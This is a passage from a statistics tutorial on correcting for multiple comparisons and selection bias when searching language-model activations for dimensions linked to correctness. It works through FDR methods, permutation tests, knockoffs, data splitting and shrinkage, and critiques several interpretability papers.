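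*Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* points out that the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for the smallest p-value is the same as Bonferroni's. The method has no advantage if only one dimension stands out. It helps when many dimensions differ, because each additional small p-value loosens the cutoff for the others. In the example where all 4,096 dimensions have a true d of 0.30, about 40 pass the Bonferroni threshold, but Benjamini-Hochberg finds about 1,700, which gives a much better idea of how widely the model spreads the information.

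### Correlated dimensions

If the tests are independent, the false discovery rate is at most q × m₀/m. The same limit applies under positive regression dependence, which roughly means that a large p-value on one unrelated dimension never makes large p-values on other dimensions less likely. Two-sided tests on correlated dimensions do not generally meet this condition.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can exceed its limit on the false discovery rate when two-sided tests are correlated. For about twenty years, statisticians believed that the limit held even then. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved this with a counterexample found by GPT-5.6 Pro. In the counterexample, one hidden factor affects all the tests, and the false discovery rate exceeds 1.04% when the limit is 1%. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the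 Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, showed that the rate can reach at least 6.3% when the limit is 5%.

How far the false discovery rate can exceed its limit is unclear. In *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, Wei (2026) proved an upper bound that holds for any number of normally distributed test statistics with any correlations. For a limit of 5%, the bound is about 41%, far above the worst known example. The known examples need carefully arranged correlations, so they are weak evidence of a large excess in real activation vectors.

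A more practical problem is that the guarantee covers only the average over many datasets. *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not* (Sun, 2026) simulated 10,000 tests, 10% of them with a real effect, and set the limit at 10%. With independent tests, the share of false positives among significant results averaged 9%, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. With a typical correlation of 0.1 between tests, the average stayed at 9%, but the standard deviation rose to about 5 points.

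Stronger correlations can produce long lists of significant features that are all false. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* (Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues, 2025) reports t-tests on simulated datasets with 10,000 features and no real differences between the groups. Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% correctly found nothing in more than 95% of the datasets, but in some of the others it declared up to 20% of the features significant. In real metabolite data with shuffled labels, it sometimes declared about 85% significant. As with uncorrected tests, a long list therefore doesn't prove that any of the differences are real.

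The Benjamini-Yekutieli method keeps the false discovery rate at or below q under any dependence between the tests. It does this by replacing q in the Benjamini-Hochberg method with q divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 8.9 for m = 4,096 tests. This stricter threshold gives it less power than Benjamini-Hochberg to find real differences.

The next table compares the methods when 410 of the 4,096 dimensions have a true d of 0.5 and the rest are unrelated to correctness. It assumes 100 outputs per group and independent errors.

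| Method, at 5% | Required \|t\| | Real dimensions found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.97 | 386 | 184 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | about 2.9 | 298 | 14 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | about 3.7 | 173 | 1 |
| Bonferroni or Holm | 4.49 | 73 | 0.05 |

Benjamini-Hochberg finds four times as many real dimensions as Bonferroni, and only 4.5% of the dimensions it lists are false positives. However, the false positives are concentrated near the cutoff, where they make up about one dimension in four. A researcher who picks an interesting dimension from the bottom of the list therefore has a much higher than 5% chance of choosing a false positive.

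### The max-statistic permutation test

The Bonferroni correction allows for every possible pattern of correlation between tests, so it is stricter than necessary for any particular dataset. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* gives the example of two methods that turn out to be identical. Testing both adds no information but makes the significance threshold stricter. Two identical dimensions in an activation vector would have the same effect.

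Westfall and Young described a method in the 1990s that learns the correlations from the data. In the running example, it works as follows:

1. Compute |t| for all 4,096 dimensions with the true labels.
2. Shuffle the 200 labels, leave the activation vectors unchanged, and compute all 4,096 values again.
3. Record only the largest |t|.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 1,000 times.

The threshold is the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed. A dimension's corrected p-value is the share of maxima at least as large as its own |t|, after adding the true labelling to the 1,000 shuffles:

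$$p_i = \frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffles with } \max_j |t_j| \ge |t_i|\}}{1{,}001}$$

Shuffling preserves the correlations between dimensions, so the threshold depends on them. If the dimensions are independent, the threshold is about 4.48, almost the same as Bonferroni's. If they are so correlated that they amount to 400 independent tests, the threshold falls to about 3.9, and a dimension with a true d of 0.5 passes 36% of the time instead of 18%. The researcher doesn't need to estimate the effective number of tests, because the recorded maxima already reflect it.

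The test limits the familywise error rate if correct and incorrect outputs have the same joint distribution on the unrelated dimensions. Dimensions with real differences can only make the threshold stricter, since the maximum over all dimensions is never below the maximum over the unrelated ones. Westfall and Young's step-down version recovers some of the power lost to this stricter threshold by removing the dimensions already found significant and recalculating the threshold for the rest.

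Shuffling also avoids relying on the far tail of the t-distribution, which may be inaccurate for latents that are mostly zero. A researcher could instead use shuffling to compute a p-value for each dimension and then apply Bonferroni, but reaching a p-value of 0.000012 would take more than 80,000 shuffles. Using the maximum takes far fewer, because the researcher only has to locate its top 5%. According to Kanduri and colleagues, geneticists increasingly consider permutation the gold standard for genome-wide studies, where neighbouring sites are correlated.

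Step 3 uses t rather than the raw difference because otherwise a few dimensions with very large values would supply nearly every maximum, and a dimension with small values could never pass.

### Shuffling with several outputs per question

Shuffling individual labels assumes that the outputs are independent. In the earlier example with ten outputs per question and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, t is 1.9 times too large under the true labelling. Shuffling the outputs one by one splits each question's outputs across both groups, so the recorded maxima lack this inflation and the threshold is too low. In a large dataset, the threshold would be about 4.4, and roughly 95 of 4,096 unrelated dimensions would exceed it.

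The shuffles must preserve the structure of the data. If the model always gets a question right or always gets it wrong, all outputs for that question must receive the same label in each shuffle. When the questions have equal numbers of outputs, this amounts to shuffling the labels of the questions. If a question has both correct and incorrect outputs, the researcher should shuffle labels only within that question. For matched pairs, this means tossing a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its labels. Robbani applied the same principle in an intervention experiment with 12 pairs of demographic groups. The 20 questions for each pair were related, so Robbani flipped signs for whole pairs rather than individual questions.

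Shuffling the labels correctly, by whole question, can reveal how little data there is. Suppose the outputs come from six questions, three that the model always gets right and three that it always gets wrong. There are only 20 ways to label three questions as right and three as wrong, and reversing all the labels gives the same |t|. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.1, however many outputs the researcher samples per question.

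### Repeating the whole search in every shuffle

The maximum recorded in each shuffle must come from the same search as the reported result. Suppose the researcher who tried 32 layers and two ways of reading the vectors runs the permutation test only on the 4,096 dimensions of the best combination. The threshold would be about 4.5, but if all 262,144 candidates are independent and unrelated to correctness, the largest |t| exceeds 4.5 in 96% of datasets. Repeating the choice of layer and reading method in each shuffle would raise the threshold to about 5.4.

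The same applies to any other step that uses the labels, such as choosing between t and AUROC or keeping only latents that fire at different rates in the two groups. A researcher who fits a direction to the data has to refit it for each shuffle. Steps that ignore the labels don't need repeating because shuffling cannot change their outcome. For example, a researcher can discard all latents that fire on fewer than ten of the 200 outputs before starting the test.

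### Knockoffs

*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) introduced knockoffs, which are artificial features added as controls to limit the false discovery rate. The researcher generates a copy of each latent without looking at the labels. Swapping any latents with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the values unchanged. An unrelated latent and its copy are then equally likely to appear useful.

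The researcher trains one classifier on the originals and copies together and compares the weights it gives them:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

Here βⱼ is the weight of latent j and β̃ⱼ the weight of its copy. For an unrelated latent, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W below −τ therefore estimates how many unrelated ones have W above τ. The method selects all latents with W ≥ τ, using the smallest τ for which

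$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge \tau\}} \le q$$

Unlike a t-test, the knockoff method tests whether a latent helps predict the label when all the other latents are already available. If two latents carry the same information, the method may select neither, even if both clearly separate the groups.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar applied this method to Pythia-70M, a small open language model, to find latents that help predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, without using the labels, and ran the test on 4,096 sentences. With q set to 0.1, the method selected 129 latents, so at most 11 others had a W at least as far below zero as the selection threshold was above it.

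Enkhbayar generated the copies from a multivariate normal distribution with the same averages and covariances as the latents. The abstract correctly mentions a "Gaussian surrogate for the latent distribution", but the paper also lists among its contributions a guarantee that requires no assumption of normality. That guarantee doesn't strictly apply, because the latents and their copies are not interchangeable. For example, one of the highest-ranked latents fires on only 5% of the sentences and is exactly zero on the rest, while its copy is practically never exactly zero.

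Such a mismatch can greatly increase the false discovery rate. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) tested copies that match only averages and covariances. They worked for several kinds of data but failed to control the false discovery rate for variables that are heavy-tailed or mostly zero. In *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018), the false discovery rate was 56% when the data came from a mixture of distributions but the copies came from a single normal distribution. Fitting a mixture of three normal distributions reduced it to 18%.

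These failures do not prove that many of the 129 latents are false positives. *Deep Knockoffs* describes a check that keeps the real features, generates artificial labels from a known subset of them, and counts the selected features outside that subset. Enkhbayar does not report such a check.

Several of the paper's other conclusions don't follow from its results:

- It concludes that 75% of the latents examined carry no relevant signal. But the method may miss weak or redundant latents, so failing to select a latent does not show that it is irrelevant.
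- It interprets latents with strongly negative W as misleading. The method itself expects unrelated latents to have negative values about half the time.
- It presents the gap in W between selected and rejected latents, with a Cohen's d of 1.79, as evidence of a real separation. This is circular because W determined which latents were selected. Cutting a single bell curve at its top quarter would give a d of about 2.7 by the same formula.

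The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% is also weak evidence, because Enkhbayar measured it on the training sentences. According to the main text, the classifier used the 512 latents and their 512 copies. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 sentences, an ordinary linear classifier would get about 72% of its training sentences right even if the labels were random. According to a figure caption, however, the classifier used only the 129 selected latents, which would reduce that baseline to about 57%. The paper's classifier penalises large weights, which would lower both baselines. Accuracy on new sentences would have shown whether the classifier had learned a real difference between the groups.

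Even a valid selection would show only that a latent helps predict the label. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) note in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that controlling selection errors does not establish how altering the latent would change the model's output.

### Allowing a few errors among thousands of text concepts

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) limits the probability of making k or more false discoveries. With k = 5 and a limit of 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the list contains at most four errors. This is a compromise between a familywise limit, which may be too strict for exploration, and a false discovery rate of 5%, from which a researcher can't tell how many errors to expect in a particular list.

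Carlson, an economist, wants to find out which concepts appear more often in one group of texts than in another. He runs each text through a language model with a sparse autoencoder and records whether each latent fires anywhere in the text. He then tests thousands of these yes-or-no variables for differences between the groups. Carlson argues that their correlations are too complicated for methods that assume independence or a known type of dependence, and that Benjamini-Yekutieli loses too much power because it guards against worst-case dependence.

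His method simulates the null hypothesis with random numbers instead of shuffled labels. It calculates how far each text's values are from the average, multiplies all of that text's deviations by a single random number, and sums the results across texts. Using one number per text preserves the correlations between concepts. The method repeats this many times and records the k-th largest statistic each time. The threshold is the value that only 5% of these exceed. In the running example with independent dimensions, choosing k = 5 would lower the required |t| from about 4.5 to 3.55.

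One application uses an experiment in which some households read an explanation of inflation that blamed pent-up demand after the pandemic. A day later, they described in their own words why prices had risen. The original researchers had coded the answers by hand for 16 possible explanations. Carlson tested 5,420 concepts in 758 answers:

| Method, at 5% | Concepts found |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 97 |
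| No false discoveries (k = 1) | 106 |
| At most four false discoveries (k = 5) | 162 |

Accounting for the correlations added nine concepts, and tolerating up to four errors added another 56. The results reproduced the original finding that the households mentioned demand more often after reading the explanation. In a second experiment with 673 answers, the method found three concepts with k = 1 and 17 with k = 5. Researchers can be fairly confident that at least 13 of the 17 are real, but the method does not identify which ones.

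The same approach can limit the share of errors in a list. Four errors among 162 concepts would be 2.5%. Carlson shows that one can add the next concepts in the ranking and assume that all of them are false. Here, adding 13 more would still keep the share of errors below 10% with 95% confidence.

These guarantees are approximations for large samples, and the theory requires k to be small but gives no limit. Carlson recommends assigning the texts to groups at random and raising k until the method finds clearly more concepts than it should. In one dataset, this did not happen until k was above 1,700. In his simulations, the method's error rate matches the stated rate except in the smallest samples. Researchers could run the same check on activation vectors by shuffling the correctness labels, as long as they keep related outputs together.

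### The effect sizes stay inflated

All these methods change which dimensions count as significant, but they don't correct the inflated effect estimates. In the example with 410 real dimensions, the true d is 0.5, but the dimensions that pass have an average estimated d of about 0.56 with Benjamini-Hochberg, 0.63 with Benjamini-Yekutieli and 0.71 with Bonferroni. Effect sizes can be overstated even when there are no false positives. When all 4,096 dimensions have a true d of 0.30, the 1,700 that Benjamini-Hochberg finds are all real, but their estimated d averages 0.43.

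## Estimating the effect of a dimension that the data selected

The simplest way to avoid an inflated effect size is to measure the effect in outputs that weren't used to choose the dimension. A researcher who can't set any outputs aside can instead correct the original estimate, but the correction requires assumptions about the other dimensions or about how the dimension was chosen.

### Choosing on one half, measuring on the other

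In the running example, the researcher randomly divides the 200 outputs into two halves, each with 50 correct and 50 incorrect outputs. The first half serves to rank the 4,096 dimensions and pick the top one. The second half serves only to measure d for that dimension. As before, the estimate on the second half is the true effect plus an error:

$$\hat d_i^{(2)} = d_i + e_i^{(2)}$$

The ranking depends only on the first half, and the two halves contain independent outputs. Knowing that dimension i won therefore says nothing about its error in the second half, which still averages about zero:

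$$E\left[\hat d_i^{(2)} \mid i \text{ won on the first half}\right] = d_i$$

When all dimensions have a true d of 0.30, the dimension with the largest observed difference has an average d of 0.84 on the full data. Selecting the dimension on the first half of the data and estimating its d on the second half gives 0.30 on average.

The researcher has to keep the sign from the first half. If the dimension was higher for correct outputs in the first half but is lower for them in the second, the estimate is negative. Taking the absolute value again would give a dimension unrelated to correctness an average d of 0.16. The second half needs only one test, so the ordinary threshold of 0.05 applies.

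The argument holds however the researcher chose the dimension. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, count this as a main advantage of splitting, because the researcher can explore the first half without following a fixed rule.

### What the split costs

With 50 outputs per group, the standard error of d rises from 0.14 to 0.20. The choice of dimension also becomes less reliable, because the researcher ranks the dimensions using only half the data. Suppose one dimension has a true d of 0.8 and the others are unrelated to correctness. The table shows the effect of using different shares of the 100 outputs per group to choose the dimension.

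| Choosing / measuring | Real dimension ranks first | Then reaches p < 0.05 | Both | Standard error of its d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 53% | 98% | 52% | 0.21 |
| 70 / 30 | 78% | 86% | 67% | 0.27 |
| 80 / 20 | 86% | 69% | 60% | 0.33 |

Testing all dimensions on the full data with the Bonferroni threshold would detect the dimension that really differs about 87% of the time. A researcher who mainly wants to know whether a difference exists should therefore use the full data and a corrected threshold. Splitting the data is better for estimating how large the difference is.

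A worse choice also matters if someone acts on it. In simulations based on a trial of job training at 13 sites, *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) found that choosing the best site using half of the data, rather than all of it, lowered the average true effect of the chosen site by $514 in earnings, or more than a quarter.

### Repeated splits and nested cross-validation

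With a single split, selection and measurement each use only half the outputs, and the result depends on which outputs fall in which half. Cross-validation reduces both problems. With five folds, the researcher chooses a dimension on 160 outputs, measures it on the other 40, and repeats this until every output has been used once for measurement. The average of the five estimates is less noisy than any one of them, but noisier than the average of five independent estimates would be, because any two of the selection sets share three quarters of their outputs.

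If the researcher also has to choose a layer or the number of dimensions for a probe, that choice needs its own data. Nested cross-validation provides it:

1. Set aside one of the five folds.
2. Divide the other 160 outputs into folds again, and use these inner folds to compare layers and other settings.
3. With the best settings, choose the dimension or train the probe on all 160 outputs.
4. Measure the result on the fold set aside in step 1.
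5. Repeat for the other four folds and average.

The five rounds may choose different dimensions in different layers, in which case their average describes the selection procedure rather than any one dimension. In the example with one real dimension at d = 0.8, selecting on half of the data picks the real dimension 53% of the time and an unrelated one otherwise. The average over many datasets is therefore 0.53 × 0.8 ≈ 0.42, although no dimension has an effect of that size. With five folds, the average would be about 0.69, because selecting on more data picks the real dimension more often.

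Reporting the average held-out d of the dimension that wins most often across many splits brings back almost the entire bias. All 200 outputs have helped to choose that dimension, and for a fixed dimension, the held-out estimates from many random splits average out to roughly its estimate on the full data.

### Selection stability as a separate result

How often the same dimension is selected is worth reporting alongside the held-out effect, because the effect alone doesn't show whether the choice of dimension was arbitrary. If all 4,096 dimensions have a true d of 0.30, the selected dimension changes from dataset to dataset, but 0.30 is the right effect for each of them. A researcher who saw only that the selection was unstable might wrongly conclude that there is no signal.

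A dimension looks more stable across random halves of one dataset than it would across new datasets, because the halves overlap. Even if no dimension is related to correctness, the one that ranks first on all 200 outputs also ranks first in roughly 7% of random halves, compared with the 1 in 4,096 expected in a new dataset. Repeating the splits with shuffled labels shows how much stability chance alone produces. By that standard, the attention head that Robbani found in 87 of 200 random halves was fairly stable.

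### When held-out data is not held out

The proof that splitting works assumes that the two halves are independent. They aren't if outputs for the same question end up in both. Suppose each group of 100 outputs comes from ten questions with ten outputs each, and the intraclass correlation is 0.3. A random split puts about five outputs from every question in each half. The variance of a group average within a half is then 0.3/10 = 0.030 from the questions, which both halves share, plus 0.7/50 = 0.014 from the individual outputs. About 68% of the error that led to a dimension being selected therefore reappears in the supposedly held-out half. The best of 4,096 unrelated dimensions would have a held-out d of roughly 0.8.

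This kind of split is easy to make by accident. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) examines it for ten responses per question and a 75/25 split. The probability that a question appears on both sides is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} - 0.25^{10} \approx 0.944$$

and in the paper's data, between 92.6% and 95.7% of the questions did. Splitting by question gives training and test sets of nearly the same size, so a reader can't tell from the reported sizes which method was used.

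Splitting by question may not be enough. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares an ordinary split, which puts questions about the same scientist on both sides, with a split by scientist. One type of detector scored noticeably higher under the ordinary split, although part of that increase may come from another difference between the two evaluations.

Leaks can also make a result look worse. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), the data are pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. When a random split separated a pair, the training set contained a near-copy of the test text with the opposite label, and the probe's accuracy at one layer was only 24.4%. Keeping the pairs together raised it to 56%. Anyone using the leaky split to compare layers could have rejected a good layer.

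In other data, grouping makes little difference. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* compared ordinary cross-validation with a version that kept all variants of a problem in one fold, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.003 across five models. This is good evidence that the probes had not simply memorised the problems, but getting it required running the grouped version.

Choices made on the test data also bias the estimate. The most familiar example is picking the best layer, but choosing a cutoff is enough to cause this. If a researcher chooses the cutoff and its direction on 50 correct and 50 incorrect test outputs, an unrelated dimension will classify about 58% of them correctly on average. Duplicated benchmark items have a similar effect. If a fifth of the held-out outputs are copies of outputs used for selection, about a fifth of the selected dimension's estimation error carries over to the held-out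 estimate.

*The Detectability Gap* (2026) lists useful checks for its hallucination detectors. No detector scores a prompt it was trained on, preprocessing uses only the training folds, and the researchers look for duplicates. Shuffling the labels reduces performance to chance, as it should. However, the label shuffle can reveal a leak between outputs for the same question only if the researcher shuffles whole questions, as in the permutation test.

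### Shrinkage with Tweedie's formula

A researcher who wants to use all 200 outputs for both steps can estimate the bias from the other dimensions. With 100 outputs per group, each t-statistic is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1 around a true value μ, which is the true d divided by 0.141. Write z for the observed t-statistic, g for the distribution of the true values across dimensions, and p for the resulting distribution of the observed ones. Then

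$$p(z) = \int \varphi(z-\mu)\,g(\mu)\,d\mu, \qquad p'(z) = \int (\mu - z)\,\varphi(z-\mu)\,g(\mu)\,d\mu$$

The second integral equals p(z) times the average of μ − z among dimensions with an observed value of z. Dividing by p(z) gives Tweedie's formula:

$$E[\mu \mid z] = z + \frac{d}{dz}\ln p(z)$$

The only unknown in the formula is p, which the researcher can estimate from a histogram of the 4,096 t-statistics without knowing the true effects. Robbins first reported the formula in 1956, and Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) studied it as a correction for the largest of many estimates.

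If the histogram is a bell curve with centre m and standard deviation s, the formula becomes z − (z − m)/s². The examples below differ only in the shape of the histogram.

| The 4,096 t-statistics | Largest t | Its d | d after Tweedie's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 0, standard deviation 1 (no real effects) | 3.9 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Centre 2.12, standard deviation 1 (all have d = 0.30) | 5.9 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
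| Centre 0, standard deviation 1.5 (varied real effects) | 5.7 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

In the last row, for instance, the corrected t is 5.7 − 5.7/2.25 = 3.17, and 3.17 × 0.141 = 0.45. The winning dimensions in the last two rows look almost equally strong before the correction, and no one could detect the difference from their own data alone.

p is hardest to estimate at the winner's value, because few or no other dimensions have values that extreme. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, describe the usual method for genetic data, which is to count the statistics in narrow bins and fit a smooth curve to the counts. They tested five ways to stabilise the ends of the curve. One makes the logarithm of p a straight line beyond the tenth most extreme value at each end.

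Correlated dimensions are a more serious problem for activation vectors. A few common factors can widen the histogram by chance even when no effect is real. If its standard deviation were 1.2, the formula would count the extra width as real effects and keep 31% of each estimate. The method also assumes that the effects in all the dimensions come from the same distribution. Combining a layer full of real effects with many layers that have none would shrink the estimates of the real ones too much.

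Many researchers simplify the task by assuming that the true effects follow a normal distribution. Andrews and colleagues tested this assumption on estimates of how growing up in different neighbourhoods affects later income. In simulations for 50 US regions, the resulting intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time. They did worse on average where the normal distribution fitted poorly.

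### Conditioning on the selection

Another approach uses the same data that selected the dimension but corrects for the fact that only a large estimate could have been selected. For a dimension that passed the Bonferroni threshold, the corrected estimate is the true effect that makes the observed estimate most likely among estimates that pass. At that true effect, the average of the estimates that pass equals the observed estimate. An observed d of 0.68 is corrected to 0.30, which reverses the earlier calculation from true effect to average passing estimate for the Bonferroni threshold.

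The correction is very sensitive near the threshold, where it would reduce an observed d of 0.65 to only 0.07. It also ignores ranking, since it treats each dimension as if no others existed. Forde and colleagues found that such methods tended to perform worse than those that use all the estimates, both in simulations and in real genetic data.

When a dimension is chosen by rank, its |t| must exceed the runner-up's. If the errors are independent, its t therefore follows a normal distribution truncated to values with |t| above the runner-up's. Andrews and colleagues use this truncated distribution to construct an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low, and an interval that contains the true effect 95% of the time whichever dimension wins. They also describe a projection interval, which is wide enough to cover all the dimensions at once, and a hybrid method, which applies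 the truncated-distribution calculation within a very wide projection interval.

Here are the results for a clear winner and a near tie among 4,096 independent dimensions:

| Method | t = 6.0, runner-up 4.0 | t = 4.0, runner-up 3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.85 (0.57 to 1.13) | 0.57 (0.29 to 0.84) |
| Conditional | 0.84 (0.51 to 1.13) | −0.40 (−4.7 to 0.71) |
| Projection (interval only) | 0.23 to 1.47 | −0.05 to 1.18 |
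| Hybrid | 0.84 (0.50 to 1.13) | −0.09 (−0.12 to 0.72) |

Conditioning on the selection hardly changes the result for the clear winner. In the near tie, which is typical of data without real effects, the conditional interval is too wide to be useful. An observed value just above its lower limit suggests a small true effect but gives little information about how small.

The job-training trial had a clear winner. The San Jose site raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but a replication at 12 other sites found a loss of $1,135. The winner's curse does not seem to explain this gap, because the conditional and hybrid estimates for San Jose differed from the original by at most $3, and the intervals they implied for the replication excluded its result. Andrews and colleagues concluded that the programme's true effects differed between the two studies, although they had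 to reconstruct the standard errors from incomplete reports.

Statisticians disagree about whether a 95% interval should be right 95% of the time for each possible winner or only on average over all of them. The hybrid interval guarantees only the average. Andrews and colleagues recommend it as the default because conditional intervals, which guarantee coverage for each winner, can be very wide. Neufeld and colleagues prefer the conditional guarantee. In their simulation with one real effect, Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% when the wrong candidate won. A researcher who picked the wrong dimension would then also be more likely to be wrong about its effect. *Valuing Winners* (2026) reports that the hybrid intervals were wider than necessary in its simulations.

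All of these calculations require an explicit selection rule, which a researcher who browsed several layers and settled on an interesting dimension doesn't have. The rule can be complicated, though. Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, worked out the selection condition for image regions that a neural network had singled out. In a brain scan without a tumour, the selected region had an ordinary p-value near zero and a corrected one of 0.43. Their method assumes normal noise with a known variance and a network built from piecewise linear operations.

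Some methods, such as data carving, combine splitting with conditioning. The researcher chooses a dimension using one part of the data, then estimates its effect using all the data, conditional on that choice. According to Neufeld and colleagues, carving is more powerful than a plain split but is harder to compute and generally lacks ready-made software. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead add random noise to the selection. Their method gives shorter intervals than existing methods and chooses almost as well as an ordinary ranking.

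### Truth Neurons: a careful split and a reused benchmark

In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) took explicit precautions against circular analysis. They looked for neurons that help a model choose true answers, using TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Each question had one true and one false answer, labelled A and B in random order. They searched units in the attention blocks as well as feed-forward neurons.

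They compared attributions instead of activations. An attribution estimates how much a neuron contributes to the probability of an answer. To compute it, they moved the neuron's activation in small steps from a baseline to its actual value and added up the effect on that probability. For each neuron and question, they subtracted the attribution for the false answer from the attribution for the true one. A neuron qualified if its average difference across questions was significantly above zero in a one-sided t-test with Bonferroni correction.

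They kept only questions that the model answered correctly, and only neurons whose attributions were among the largest on at least 40% of those questions. They selected the neurons on one half of the data and tested them on the other. For the test, they set the activations of the selected neurons to zero and measured accuracy ten times with the answers in different orders. As a control, they suppressed the same number of random neurons.

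| Model | Neurons | TruthfulQA accuracy | Random neurons suppressed | Truth neurons suppressed | Change on TriviaQA | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35 | 65.7% | 65.9% | 58.6% | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 114 | 55.6% | 55.5% | 49.9% | −3.4 | −7.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 655 | 50.8% | 51.4% | 49.4% | −0.6 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 62.2% | 62.1% | 43.3% | −7.7 | −7.4 |
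| Mistral Nemo 12B | 181 | 58.1% | 58.5% | 50.0% | −11.3 | −0.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 75 | 61.9% | 61.9% | 49.4% | −9.2 | −3.0 |

The last two columns give changes in percentage points on two other question sets.

The split keeps selection from biasing the t-tests, but apparently not the accuracy figures. The paper measures accuracy on TruthfulQA and mentions no questions set aside for this, so the measurement probably included the questions used to select and test the neurons. The attributions already estimate how much each neuron favours the true answer on these questions, so suppressing the neurons with the largest attributions should reduce accuracy on the same questions even if those attributions are partly due to chance.

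The choice of threshold is a clearer problem. Li and colleagues report in an appendix that they started with an attribution threshold of 20% of the maximum, then adjusted it for each model until suppression made a "noticeable performance difference" without destroying the model's ability to follow instructions. The final thresholds range from 1% to 25%. They therefore selected neurons partly by the size of the performance drop, but did not select the random neurons that way. A fair control would be a harmful set found by searching through random sets in the same way.

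The significance tests compare ten repetitions that differ only in the order of the answers, so they show that the drop does not depend on that order, but not that it would occur with new questions. With 790 questions, sampling alone gives a single accuracy figure a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. This is more than the 1.4-point drop of OLMo 2 7B, although comparing answers to the same questions would reduce the uncertainty.

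TriviaQA and MMLU provide better evidence because neither was used to select the neurons. Accuracy fell in 11 of 12 cases, by an average of about 5 points on TriviaQA and 7 on MMLU, so the neurons probably matter not only for the questions used to select them. But the paper reports no random control on these datasets, so the drops may partly reflect general damage. OLMo 2 7B lost 23 points on MMLU, ending near the 25% expected from guessing, but lost almost nothing on TriviaQA. It was at chance on TruthfulQA from the start, so many of its correct answers during selection were probably guesses.

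### NeuroActiSep: selecting on one dataset, testing on others

In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) separated selection from evaluation further by using different datasets. They selected neurons on CounterFact, a collection of simple facts, and used them to predict hallucinations on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They trained the final classifier on labels from these two datasets but did not use those labels to select neurons.

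The study collected 4,000 correct and 4,000 hallucinated answers for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and read the neurons at the last token of the prompt. A neuron's score is the difference between the two groups' averages of a quantity derived from its activation, multiplied by the length of the vector through which the neuron acts on the rest of the model. Neurons with large values tend to score higher because the score is not divided by the spread within groups.

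For the final selection, the paper ranked all neurons on the training set of each of three folds and gave a vote to every neuron near the top. It then sorted neurons by number of votes and broke ties by average score. All paraphrases of a fact stayed in the same fold. Voting favours neurons that rank highly in several subsets, but any two of the three training sets share half of their data, so three votes are weaker evidence than high rankings in three separate samples would be. The paper doesn't report how many of the selected neurons got all three votes.

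The number of selected neurons equalled the number of dimensions in the model's activation vectors. The table compares the AUROC of a small neural network trained on these neurons with that of the same kind of network trained on the last layer's activation vectors.

| | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, selected neurons | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| TriviaQA, activation vectors | 0.826 | 0.839 | 0.820 |
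| TruthfulQA, selected neurons | 0.769 | 0.701 | 0.761 |
| TruthfulQA, activation vectors | 0.746 | 0.709 | 0.752 |

The last layer may be a weak baseline, so Derogar Odolou and colleagues also looked for the best layer, using only CounterFact. In most comparisons, the selected neurons still did about as well as the activation vectors or slightly better.

These results show that the neurons carry a signal that transfers between datasets, but not that selecting them was necessary. On CounterFact, random sets of the same size did slightly better than the selected neurons in all three models, with average AUROCs of 0.829, 0.753 and 0.768 against 0.825, 0.738 and 0.753. The highest-ranked neurons probably overlap more in the information they carry than random ones do.

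Selecting neurons helped most when the sets were small. For sizes from 4 to 256, the researchers drew 250 random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer as the selected set. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average for every model and size, by the widest margin in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, they beat it only up to 64 neurons for Mistral and 128 for Llama, and never for Qwen.

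One of the paper's comparisons does use test data to choose settings. The paper varies the number of neurons and the range of layers, and reports that at least one combination beats the last layer's activation vectors for every model and dataset. The best of many combinations has an advantage over a single competitor, especially on TruthfulQA, where results vary by several hundredths between folds. The comparisons with random sets are more reliable because they cover every size tested, not just the best one.

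## A published case: code correctness in Gemma 2

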